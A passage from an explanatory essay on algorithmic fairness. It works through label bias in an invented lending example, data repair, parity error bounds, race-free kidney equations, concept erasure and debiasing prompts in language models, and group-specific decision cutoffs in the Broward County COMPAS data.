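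The same explanation fits an earlier simulation by Wick and colleagues (2019). Their debiased models beat the ordinary one on fair data when the bias was in the labels, but nearly all failed to do so when it was in the selection of people. The exception measured the group difference on a separate, unbiased sample. One result in Favier and colleagues' study didn't fit the theory. Reweighing, which gives some people's records more weight in training, should have countered selection bias but performed disappointingly. The researchers guessed that their choice of model was responsible.

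### How much of the lender's loss could be false

Each of the invented lender's 150 swaps replaced someone in group A with a recorded 90% chance of repaying by someone in group B with a recorded 40% chance. If the true rate for the newly approved people is r, the swaps add

150 × (0.9 − r)

defaults. When the records are right, r is 0.4 and the answer is 75. The table shows what happens if the records are right about everyone except people in group B with missed payments. There are 500 of them, and the records list 300 as defaulters.

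| True repayment rate, r | False defaults among the 300 | Extra defaults from the swaps | True accuracy, clean records only | True accuracy, equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 75 | 79.5% | 72.0% |
| 0.65 | 125 | 37.5 | 73.3% | 69.5% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 30 | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 0.9 | 250 | 0 | 67.0% | 67.0% |

In every row, accuracy calculated from the lender's own records would be 79.5% for one policy and 72.0% for the other. True accuracy falls for both policies as r rises, because both refuse more people who would have repaid.

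The loss shrinks in proportion to the label bias. If bias accounts for half of the 50-point difference between the swapped applicants, the real loss is half the measured one. The loss disappears only if bias accounts for the whole difference, and if the bias is larger still, the swaps would prevent defaults.

The loss can remain even when base rates are equal. At r = 0.7, 80% of each group would repay, but the swaps would still add 30 defaults. The payment record would still separate good risks from bad ones, and fewer people in group B would have a clean record. Blum and Stangl avoid this case by assuming that the best rule approves the same share of each group.

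The loss would also be smaller if the records overstate how often group A repays. If only 80% of its clean-record applicants really repay, the swaps add 60 defaults instead of 75. But if the records overstate how often group B repays, and r is really 0.3, the swaps add 90 defaults.

Favier and colleagues show how to check whether label bias could explain a recorded gap. They assume that errors depend only on a person's group and true outcome, so within each group the recorded outcomes mislabel repayers with clean records as often as repayers with missed payments. In group B, 90% of people with clean records are recorded as repayers, so no more than 10% of the group's repayers can have been mislabelled. The group's true base rate is then at most 72%, compared with the recorded 65%. If group A's recorded outcomes are right, at least half of the 15-point gap in base rates is real. In that case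 r is at most 0.44, and the swaps still add about 68 defaults.

Label bias of this even kind could explain the whole gap only if the records also listed some of group A's defaulters as repayers. Both groups would then have a true base rate between 67% and 72%. Favier and colleagues prove that when one such explanation fits the data, several usually do, so the lender can't determine from the data alone which is right.

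The larger values of r in the table occur only if errors are concentrated among people with missed payments. That could happen if, for example, a collection agency failed to credit late payments from people it already considered bad risks, and did so mostly in group B's neighbourhoods.

### Auditing the record

A lender should first ask who recorded the outcome and how much judgement was involved. There is little room for prejudice if a bank's payment system logs each instalment, more if a collector decides when to declare a loan in default, and more still if a loan officer rates applicants. The lender should also ask whether the recorded event is the one it cares about. In the 2003 credit scores, a neglected store card counted as default, and in the health algorithm, cost counted as need.

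Whose outcomes are missing also matters. Liao and Naghizadeh note that when a lender wrongly labels an applicant unqualified and refuses the loan, it never sees the repayments that would have corrected the label. Collecting more data in the same way won't reveal the mistake.

The next step is to find a second measure of the outcome. The lender could check a sample of recorded defaults against bank statements, or compare its records with another lender's records of the same borrowers. To learn about refused applicants, it would have to lend to some of them. Of 100 randomly chosen borrowers in group B with missed payments, about 40 would repay if the records were right, and about 90 if biased records explained the whole apparent loss of accuracy from debiasing, give or take ten in each case. If the records were right, the trial would lead to about 50 more defaults than 100 loans to people with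 clean records. A second measure can be biased too, as the pupils' school results probably were, so it helps most when its errors are likely to have a different source.

The lender can then calculate the label bias needed to break even, meaning the amount at which the swaps cost nothing. If the only errors are repayers listed as defaulters, the break-even share of mislabelled repayers is

1 − (recorded repayment rate of the newly approved ÷ true repayment rate of those they replace)

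which here is 1 − 0.4/0.9, or 56%. It is easier to compare with an audit when stated as a share of recorded defaults. Of the 300 people in group B with missed payments whom the records list as defaulters, 250 would have to be repayers, or five in every six.

Suppose the lender audits a random 100 of those 300 files and finds that ten of the people had in fact repaid. It would then estimate that 30 of the 300 defaults are false, so r is 0.46 and the swaps add 66 defaults instead of 75. Allowing for sampling error, the true number of added defaults is probably between 59 and 70.

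## Removing group information from the data, and what is lost with it

A lender that has audited its records and still expects a real loss of accuracy must choose where to intervene, and the earliest point is the data. If the features reveal nothing about an applicant's group, no predictor trained on them can favour either group, whatever learning method the developers use. But a feature like the payment record can carry information about both group and repayment, so removing the first may remove some of the second.

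### Repairing a feature rank by rank

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this idea into a test and a procedure. The test is to guess each person's group from the other features and then average the two groups' error rates. Tossing a coin gives a balanced error rate of 50%. They prove that a dataset allows an approval ratio of 0.8 or less, the benchmark of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, exactly when someone can guess the groups with a balanced error rate of at most

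1/2 − β/8

where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that gets approved. With the invented lender's data, the best guess is group A for a clean record and group B for missed payments. That is wrong for 20% of group A and 50% of group B, so the balanced error rate is 35%. The clean-record policy approves half of group B, which puts the limit at 43.75%. The data therefore allow a ratio below 0.8, and the policy's ratio is indeed 0.625.

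The repair changes the numerical features one at a time and leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged. For each feature, the developer ranks people within their own group, finds each group's value at each rank, and replaces the values at that rank with their median. With two groups, the median is the midpoint of the two values.

Suppose women average 550 on a test, with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400, with a standard deviation of 50. A woman two standard deviations above the women's average scores 750, and a man two standard deviations above the men's average scores 500. The repair changes both scores to 625. Both groups then average 475, with a standard deviation of 75, and a person's sex can no longer be predicted from their score.

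The repair preserves the order of scores within each group, so an employer can still prefer a stronger woman to a weaker one, but it doesn't preserve the order between groups. A woman and a man who both scored 500 end up with 437.5 and 625, because she was below the women's average and he was far above the men's. This corrects the scores if the test understated men's ability, but loses information if the test measured everyone properly.

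Feldman and colleagues expected full repair to make predictions worse, so they also defined a partial version:

new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × repaired value

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman two standard deviations above average | 750 | 687.5 | 625 |
| Man two standard deviations above average | 500 | 562.5 | 625 |
| Average, women and men | 550 and 400 | 512.5 and 437.5 | 475 and 475 |
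| Share scoring above 550, women and men | 50% and 0.1% | 33% and 4% | 16% and 16% |

Half repair halves the distance between the averages, but an employer with a cutoff of 550 would still pass women about nine times as often as men. λ measures how far the data have moved, which can be quite different from how much the decisions have changed.

The payment record is an extreme case because it has only two values, 1 for a clean record and 0 for missed payments. If we rank each group by this value and break ties at random, the top 500 people in each group have clean records and keep their 1, and the bottom 200 have missed payments and keep their 0. The middle 300 in group A have clean records and the middle 300 in group B have missed payments, and all 600 get 0.5. The lender gives loans to the 1,000 people with a 1 and picks the other 300 borrowers at random from the middle, about 150 from each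 group. This is the equal-approval policy again, with 205 defaults and 72.0% accuracy.

At any λ below 1, though, this repair doesn't change any decisions. At λ = 0.5, the 300 people from group A have a value of 0.75 and the 300 from group B have 0.25, so the lender still gives its last 300 loans to group A. The half-repaired value also reveals the group of everyone in the middle. To get halfway, a lender with such coarse data has to make half of the swaps instead of moving every value halfway.

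The repair also requires knowing each person's group. Feldman and colleagues compare it to a Texas rule that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the state university, though that rule ranks students within schools instead of within races. They also point to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a city had discriminated against the majority group by setting aside the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact. An employer that repairs its data to avoid liability for disparate impact could therefore become liable for discriminating against the majority group.

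### What the repair cost on three datasets

Feldman and colleagues repaired three datasets in steps of 0.1 from λ = 0 to λ = 1. They measured utility as 1 minus the balanced error rate in predicting the recorded outcome, so a predictor that guesses scores 50%. All three datasets started with an approval ratio below 0.8, and the repair could raise each ratio above 0.8.

Full repair lowered utility much more on one dataset than on the other. On census records of 48,842 Americans, where the task was to predict incomes above $50,000 and the protected attribute was sex, utility fell from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, where the protected attribute was age, split at 25, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which made the predictor useless. Differences like this one could explain most of the disagreement about whether debiasing greatly reduces accuracy, since a researcher who had tried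 only the census data would have called the loss negligible.

Utility also fell on the third dataset, the exam results of the 118 firefighters in the *Ricci* case. But the recorded outcome was just whether a candidate's unrepaired score had reached 70%, so any repair that changed who passed counted as an error, even if the change would have led to better officers.

Feldman and colleagues suspect that the collapse on the German data has to do with the data themselves, because earlier debiasing methods did about as badly on them. Their own procedure may also have contributed. It needs values it can rank, so they first discarded features without a natural order, which left both the repaired and the unrepaired predictors with less information than a real lender would have.

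On the census data, they also repaired for race and sex together, treating each combination as a group. The loss was about the same as the larger of the two losses from repairing for race and sex separately, rather than their sum. They think the size of the dataset helped, since each combination still contained plenty of people.

Repairing features one at a time can leave some group information behind. Suppose income and debt each have the same distribution in both groups after the repair, but high earners tend to have little debt in group A and a lot in group B. Neither feature alone gives any information about the group, but the two together do.

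### The least error that exact parity allows

Better methods could reduce these losses, but only to a point. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a predictor satisfies statistical parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For the invented lender, that difference is 0.15.

The proof is short. Let p be the share of each group that the lender approves. In group A, 80% of people would repay. If p is below 0.80, the lender must be refusing at least 0.80 − p of the group who would have repaid. If p is above 0.80, it must be approving at least p − 0.80 who will default. Either way, the error rate in group A is at least |0.80 − p|, and by the same reasoning the error rate in group B is at least |p − 0.65|. Going from 0.80 to 0.65 by way of p can't be shorter than going directly, so

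error in A + error in B ≥ |0.80 − p| + |p − 0.65| ≥ 0.15

Nothing in the argument depends on the features or the learning method, so it applies to every way of transforming the data.

The bound also quantifies Hardt and colleagues' objection that parity can rule out a perfect predictor. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would have to make mistakes on purpose to reach parity. With 1,000 people in each group, it could approve 65% of both groups and refuse 150 people in group A who would have repaid, approve 80% of both and lend to 150 people in group B who would default, or choose a rate in between. Each option results in 150 mistakes among the 2,000 people, so accuracy can't exceed 92.5%, and at least one group must have an error rate of 7.5% or more.

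The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. If group B made up only 5% of applicants, the lender with perfect knowledge could approve 80% of both groups and still have an overall accuracy above 99%. That figure would hide that every mistake is a loan to someone in group B who then defaults.

Removing only part of the group information lowers the bound. If approval rates may still differ by a gap g, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 0.15 − g, which is zero when the lender tolerates a 15-point gap. Label bias can also lower the bound, because the 0.15 comes from recorded outcomes. If half of the recorded difference in base rates is false, the minimum for errors measured against true outcomes is 0.075. Whether the lender owes group B exact parity despite the lost accuracy is a moral question that the theorem does not answer.

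The actual loss can be much larger than the minimum. The equal-approval policy is wrong about 28% of each group, so the two error rates add up to 0.56, mainly because the payment record doesn't predict repayment very well. There can also be a loss when the minimum is zero, as in the earlier case where both groups had a base rate of 80% but the swaps still added 30 defaults.

### Taking race out of the kidney equation

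The lender's clean-record policy never used group membership, but some medical predictors have included race. Doctors assess kidneys by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR directly requires giving the patient a tracer, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The standard American equation, published in 2009, used creatinine, age, sex and race. It raised the estimate for a Black patient by about 16%, because earlier studies had found more creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR.

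Critics objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that the adjustment ignored the diversity among Black patients. Some institutions responded by dropping the race term, so everyone got the estimate for a non-Black patient. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared this shortcut with the old equation and with a new one fitted to the original data without race. It checked all three against measured GFR in 4,050 people, 14% of whom were Black.

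| Creatinine equation | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Race term dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

The errors are in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, and the differences were calculated from unrounded figures. Dropping the race term nearly doubled the size of the error for Black patients. Refitting returned it to about its original size, but in the opposite direction, and increased the error for everyone else. Under both race-free equations, the difference in error between the groups was more than twice as large as before. Inker and colleagues also varied the share of Black people in the data used for fitting, from none to all. This moved error from one group to the other but didn't change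 the difference between them.

The direction of an error also matters, because overestimating kidney function can delay treatment and underestimating it can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis. The old equation overestimated kidney function in Black Americans, who already suffer a disproportionate share of kidney failure. The refitted equation underestimates it, and so classifies more of them as having chronic kidney disease. With every equation, at least 85% of the estimates were within 30% of the measured value, which doctors consider accurate enough for many decisions.

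Two American kidney organisations set up a joint task force on the question in July 2020. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force weighed six considerations, including accuracy and the consequences for care, and recommended that all American laboratories adopt the refitted equation immediately. It accepted a larger difference in average error between the groups to get a single formula for everyone.

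Measuring a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, could reduce the accuracy lost by removing race. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations for estimating GFR from both creatinine and cystatin C were more accurate than those using creatinine alone, and differed less between the groups. Later work mostly agrees. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found the same average error of 1.8 units for Black and non-Black participants with the combined equations, although the figure for Black participants is uncertain by more than four units either way. In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* studied adults with moderate kidney disease. The refitted creatinine equation was less accurate for Black patients than for white ones, but the equations containing cystatin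 C showed no sign of this difference. The English researchers also found that dropping the race term from the older equations didn't significantly reduce accuracy for Black patients, so the American figures may not apply everywhere.

### Erasing a concept from a language model

A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The list has no column for race or sex that a developer could delete, and information about either may be spread across many of the numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions. If biographies of women lie further along some direction in that space than biographies of men, that direction encodes sex, and concept erasure removes it.

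Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, describe a common form of the operation. The developer finds the k directions that vary most closely with the group, makes them the columns of a matrix U, and replaces each representation x with

x − UUᵀx

The subtracted term is the part of x that lies along those directions. For example, if a representation were (3, 2) and its first number encoded sex, the result would be (0, 2). A larger k removes more, so k sets the strength of the debiasing in whole-number steps.

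Whether erasure reduces accuracy depends on what else the deleted directions encode. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that erasure does not reduce accuracy when the directions that predict the outcome are at right angles to those that reveal the group. When some directions do both, deleting them can increase the error. The paper's method therefore first removes all the shared directions, then adds them back one at a time. Adding them back never increases the error, but it can bring back the group difference. In one version, the developer picks the model with the smallest group difference among those that keep at least 95% of the original accuracy. None of this helps the invented lender, because its one useful feature is itself a shared direction.

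Deleting directions hides a person's group only from linear predictors, and a more flexible predictor can often still recover it from what remains. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, instead train a neural network to remove the group information. An encoder turns each representation into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the original from the code and the person's group. Because the decoder gets the group separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and training penalises any remaining statistical link between the code and the group.

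They tested the method on short biographies, removing gender and then predicting which of 28 professions each person had. With the older language model BERT, they reduced the accuracy of a classifier that guessed gender to about 56%, close to the 54% it would score by always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on professions fell from about 80% to about 74%. Obliviator, the best earlier method, reached only 56% to 61% on professions when gender was equally hard to guess.

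The decisions matter more to the people affected than hidden group information does, so Simai and colleagues also compared accuracy at matched levels of statistical parity. The task was to judge whether tweets were positive or negative, and the protected attribute was the writer's race, inferred from dialect. When the predictions for the two groups differed by about 3 percentage points, accuracy was about 69% with their method, about 60% with Obliviator, and about 67% with Obliviator when it could also learn from the correct answers to the task. Accuracy at the same level of parity therefore depends on the method, so someone who measures the loss with only one method may attribute to parity a loss caused by that method's weakness.

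The mathematical guarantee behind the new method assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the group. Many useful features, such as payment records, aren't, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that no method can then keep all the useful information while erasing the group completely. Even on the tweets, some group information remained. A statistical test never found it in samples of 1,000 tweets but found it in half of the samples of 5,000. Simai and colleagues also warn that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness, and that erasing too little can give a false sense of protection.

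Developers often don't know which group each user belongs to. Shao and colleagues used people's profiles instead. They predicted whether readers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, found an answer helpful, after deleting the directions that varied with what the answers' writers said about themselves in their profiles. This sometimes left a smaller group difference than erasure with explicit group labels, but it could also reduce accuracy. A profile may mention both a nationality and a degree in linguistics, and erasing with profiles removes both, even though the degree is a fair reason to expect a good answer about grammar.

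### Telling a model to be unbiased

The easiest way to debias a language model is to ask it to be unbiased. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the answers when the groups in a question really differ. It uses 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of them and treats the groups the same in the other half. Some questions are factual, such as whether one group is overrepresented in an occupation, or whether a synagogue may consider religion when it hires a director. Others depend on values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts.

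Wang and colleagues call the share of correct answers on the first half "difference awareness". Guessing would score one third. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, the two models that looked fairest on existing tests, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely got above 0.75 on the new ones. The older tests hadn't revealed the problem because most of them (32 of the 37 that Wang and colleagues reviewed) reward a model for ignoring groups.

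They then added instructions to be unbiased, in four different wordings, to the prompts of three larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, after the instruction, answer that neither sex was. This is full removal with no attempt to separate legitimate from illegitimate information, and it produced a false statement. The fall was larger on the questions about values, but the "correct" answers there reflect a position that people can reasonably reject, so the factual errors are stronger evidence. Instructing the models to pay more attention to group differences made them distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

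Those experiments date from late 2024. Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated part of the work in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), using ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6. They argue that the models can recognise relevant differences but treat everyone the same because that is easier than deciding whether a difference matters and what to do about it. They therefore had the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, and only then answer the question. This produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even though one of the competing prompts included worked examples from the test itself.

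Zhang and colleagues also searched seven of the models for units associated with each kind of treatment. When they switched off the units associated with equal treatment, scores on the questions that called for it fell by 35% on average, far more than when they switched off the same number of random units. With an ordinary prompt, six of the seven models leaned towards equal treatment on more than 70% of the questions. Both findings are consistent with the idea that the models use a shortcut.

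The success of the two-step prompt is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used only the questions about values, so they didn't test whether the prompt stops models from denying facts. Llama 3 also seems to take the shortcut in the first step now. Half of the questions called for different treatment, but the model chose it for at least 98.9% of the questions in every set. A model that nearly always chooses different treatment will score well on difference awareness even if it can't tell the two kinds of question apart. In two of the four sets, the final answers were about as good when Zhang and colleagues supplied the wrong decision for the first step as when they supplied the right one. Developers therefore can't yet rely on a prompt to separate legitimate group differences from illegitimate ones.

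## Keeping the predictor and changing the cutoff

A lender can train the most accurate predictor it can on unaltered data and change only the decisions it makes from the scores. The invented lender's 150 swaps work this way. Its scores stay at 0.9 for a clean record and 0.4 for missed payments, but the score needed for a loan now depends on the applicant's group.

### Separating the forecast from the decision

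Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that someone who cares about equality should want the same forecast as someone who doesn't, and should act on that concern by changing the cutoffs. Suppose the lender has decided to make 650 loans to group B. It will want to lend to the 650 of the 1,000 applicants who are most likely to repay, and the same is true for group A. The lender's concern for equality affects how many loans each group gets, but it still needs the forecast to choose the borrowers within each group. However it divides the loans, a worse forecast will lead it to choose borrowers who are less likely to repay.

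The forecast should then use group membership whenever that improves it, because a predictor without that information may rank people badly within a group. In the earlier example of the two postcodes, a predictor that uses only the postcode scores East above West because more of group A live in East. It therefore ranks group B's applicants by postcode, even though postcode is unrelated to repayment within group B.

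In college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including variables such as race in a predictor could increase both equity and efficiency. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) reports that removing race from a ranking algorithm made the top of the ranking less diverse without meaningfully raising its academic merit.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, give a formal version. A planner has a fixed number of places and attaches a weight to good outcomes in each group. The planner estimates each person's expected outcome without using the weights, then multiplies the estimate by the group's weight and gives the places to the people with the highest results.

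For the lender, a person in group B with missed payments is worth 0.4 times group B's weight, and a person in group A with a clean record is worth 0.9 times group A's. The lender gains by approving the first instead of the second once group B's weight is more than 2.25 times group A's. Everybody in group B then outranks everybody in group A, so the lender would approve all of group B and only 300 people in group A. The jump is so abrupt because there are only two scores, but it also shows that weighting a group's outcomes is different from wanting equal approval rates. A planner who wants parity has to value the group's share of places directly, as Kleinberg and colleagues' planner does.

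The result holds even if the recorded outcomes are biased, as long as they carry some information about the true ones. In Blum and Stangl's setting, the records list half of group B's repayers as defaulters, so strong applicants in that group appear to repay 40% of the time and weak ones 10%. A planner can fit the records accurately and then double both figures, but only if the planner knows how large the errors are.

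Rambachan and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on which outcome matters, though they acknowledge that people often don't. That disagreement was the whole problem with the health algorithm that predicted costs. Separately, they consider predictors built by private firms, some of them prejudiced. They would have regulators require these firms to disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, but otherwise leave training unrestricted. That advice assumes that people with the same observed features have the same average outcomes in both groups, and that the regulator wants only to prevent discrimination.

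### The cutoff theorem

Given a forecast, the decision-maker still needs a rule for using it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out the best one for a court that decides whom to detain before trial. Let p be a defendant's chance of committing a violent crime if released, and let c, a number between 0 and 1, be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining that defendant is worth p − c on average, so a rule d, which gives each person's chance of detention, is worth

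u(d) = average of d × (p − c)

Without any constraint, the court should detain everyone for whom p is above c and release everyone else, so the cutoff is the same for all groups.

The same reasoning gives the lender's cutoff. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 6, a loan to someone with repayment chance p is worth p − 6(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 6/7, or about 0.86. Loans to people with clean records earn 0.3 on average and loans to people with missed payments lose 3.2, so each swap costs the lender as much as 3.5 repaid loans earn.

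Now suppose the court has to detain the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the court does best by detaining the riskiest people in each group. If risk is spread differently in the two groups, the least risky person detained will have a different score in each, so the best rule has a separate cutoff for each group.

The best rule is again a cutoff within each group if the court must equalize false-positive rates, meaning detention rates among people who wouldn't have committed a violent crime. Suppose that within one group a court detains 100 people with a 10% risk and releases 150 people with a 40% risk. Of the 100 detainees, 90 would have committed no crime. If the court releases all 100 and detains the 150 instead, it still detains 90 people who would have committed no crime, so the false-positive rate stays the same. But it now detains 60 people who would have committed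 one, up from 10. It holds 50 more people and prevents 50 more crimes, which is a gain because c is below 1. Any rule that detains safer people while releasing riskier ones in the same group can be improved by a similar swap.

The proof assumes that scores vary continuously. The invented lender has only two scores, so it has to choose at random among people exactly at the cutoff, which is 0.9 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The theorem also doesn't cover full error-rate balance, where Hardt and colleagues' method uses some randomness.

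The rule keeps the same form when the decision-maker tolerates a gap. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show this for false-positive rates that may differ by a fixed amount. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove it for a fixed gap in approval rates and for a minimum approval ratio. Starting from the most accurate decisions, the lender refuses the least promising of group A's approved applicants and accepts the most promising of group B's refused ones until the gap is small enough. A tolerance of 10 percentage points takes 100 swaps and leads to 180 defaults, while a minimum ratio of 0.8 takes 78 swaps and leads to 169. A lender that later changes the tolerance only has to move the cutoffs, because the predictor stays the same.

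### The test in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used Florida records that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled for its investigation of COMPAS. The 3,377 Black and white defendants had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years of their COMPAS assessment or spent two years at liberty without such an arrest. The researchers trained their own risk model without race, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did (AUC of 0.75 against 0.73). Adding race didn't improve the model.

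For each constraint, they then looked for the cutoffs that would prevent as much violent crime as possible while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, using 70% of the defendants to set the cutoffs and the rest to test them.

| Constraint | Share of detainees whom a single cutoff would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
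|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates within bands of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If 300 of 1,000 defendants are detained, equal detention rates would mean detaining 51 people whom a single cutoff would have released, and releasing 51 riskier people in their place. The single cutoff also has a drawback, since it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones.

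The percentages are rough because they describe one county and are averages reported without margins of error. The sample leaves out people who stayed in jail, since nobody observed how they would have behaved if released. The outcome is arrest, not crime, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the estimated rise is label bias. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used violent crime partly for this reason, citing evidence that the racial make-up of arrests for violence matches what victims report. They also treated all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, though they note that jailing a child's sole carer does more harm than jailing someone without children.

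The loss was much smaller in Dutch medical school admissions, which Scheer, Hekkelman and Kattenberg (2024) studied in *The Costs of Affirmative Action*. When data-driven selection almost doubled the share of selected students from minority backgrounds, to match the share a lottery would produce, the average graduation rate fell from 65.0% to 64.4%.

### From a single cutoff to a choice between consequences

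The Broward researchers later broadened their argument in a review, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. In it, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recommended using the most accurate estimates available to treat people with similar risks similarly, whatever their group. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) expanded the review under the same title and proved that for almost every pair of risk distributions, the best decisions violate both statistical parity and equal false-positive rates.

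Their main example is screening for diabetes, where doctors might test anyone with a risk above 1.5%. That would mean testing 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To test 75% of both, doctors would have to raise the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. Both groups would be worse off, because some Asian patients would miss a test worth having and some white patients would get a test they were better off without.

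Leaving race out of the risk estimate does similar damage. According to Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test and about 9% of white patients would have an unnecessary one. But they acknowledge that race-based estimates could encourage the belief that races are inherently different.

This example is persuasive because the test's main benefits and harms fall on the patient, and anyone can have the test. A lender, however, has limited money, and an applicant may want a loan that the lender expects to lose money on, so moving the cutoffs helps some people while hurting others. The theorem also concerns exact equality. The 2023 review adds in a footnote that the spirit of the critique applies to approximate constraints too, but this is a weaker claim. Almost no two groups will have exactly equal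 approval rates under the best rule, but many will be within ten points of each other, and a constraint that allows a ten-point gap would not change the best rule for them.

Where interests do conflict, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say there is no single correct choice. They simulated a city that spends $10,000 on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and risk arrest. Black residents lived further away, so their rides cost more. The most efficient allocation got 730 more people to court and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides got 710 more people to court. In a survey of 144 Americans, only 19% chose the efficient option, and the most common choice was to match the make-up of the population. The sample is small and the city is imaginary, but many people seem willing to accept a loss like 20 appearances in 730.

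### Holding people to different standards

The simplest objection to group cutoffs is that each of the 150 people in group A who lose a loan in the swaps could fairly say they would have got it if they had been in the other group.

This complaint has a basis in American law. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected judges to apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard of review, to a policy that released a Black defendant and detained an equally risky white one. In 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

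However, different cutoffs can sometimes hold two groups to the same standard. COMPAS scores don't take sex into account, and in Broward County about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. A woman with a seven was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a five, so a court that used one cutoff for both would be stricter with women. It could correct this by setting women's cutoff two points higher, or by adding sex to the predictor, as Wisconsin has done with its sex-specific risk tools.

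Biased records can have the same effect. In Blum and Stangl's setting, a recorded score of 0.25 in group B corresponds to a true repayment rate of 0.5. A lender that wants to approve everyone with at least an even chance of repaying should therefore use a cutoff of 0.25 in group B and 0.5 in group A, which holds both groups to the same standard.

The invented lender can't make this argument, because its records are accurate and a score of 0.4 means the same thing in both groups. It has to defend the different standards on other grounds. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such grounds exist, suggesting that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run and that, in university admissions, a diverse student body may benefit all students.

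But the swaps could also hurt group B in the long run. Of the 150 people in group B who get loans through the swaps, about 60 would repay and 90 would default. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes how extra defaults of this kind can lower the disadvantaged group's average credit score and leave it worse off. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues more broadly that developers who simply minimise a measured disparity ignore both its causes and the effects of their correction. A lender that wants to help group B should therefore count the 90 defaults as a harm to group B as well as a loss to itself.

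Some remedies don't need separate cutoffs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting more data, which reduces errors for everyone. A court could also raise the cutoff for detention, so that it wrongly jails fewer people of every race, or replace jail with supervision in the community, so that its mistakes do less harm. A lender might similarly offer a smaller first loan to people with missed payments.

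### When a single cutoff discriminates

A lender can also discriminate while using perfectly calibrated scores and the same cutoff for everyone. Suppose it checks payment records only in group A and gives everyone in group B the group's average score, 0.65. The scores are calibrated, because 65% of group B repay. With a cutoff of 6/7, the lender approves 800 people in group A and nobody in group B, even though 500 people in group B have a 90% chance of repaying.

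Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a court sets out to favour white defendants. The court sorts Black defendants into risk levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, but labels every white defendant 20%. With a cutoff of 30%, it detains the riskiest Black defendants and no white ones. The researchers compare this to redlining, in which lenders judged applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored what they could have learned about each person.

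Nobody could detect the trick from the scores and outcomes alone, because the coarse scores look like scores produced in good faith from poor data. Developers can create the same pattern through carelessness, for instance by neglecting information that matters mainly for one group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the predictor as well as its decisions.

In the lending example, the lender could both improve its forecasts and narrow the gap by looking at group B's payment records. Similarly, *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) proves, in a formal model of simplified predictors, that for every simple predictor there is a more complex one that is both more efficient and more equitable. The proof does not show that a lender has the data to find it. Still, the case for a single cutoff depends on the lender having used the available information about both groups.

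### Using proxies to avoid group cutoffs

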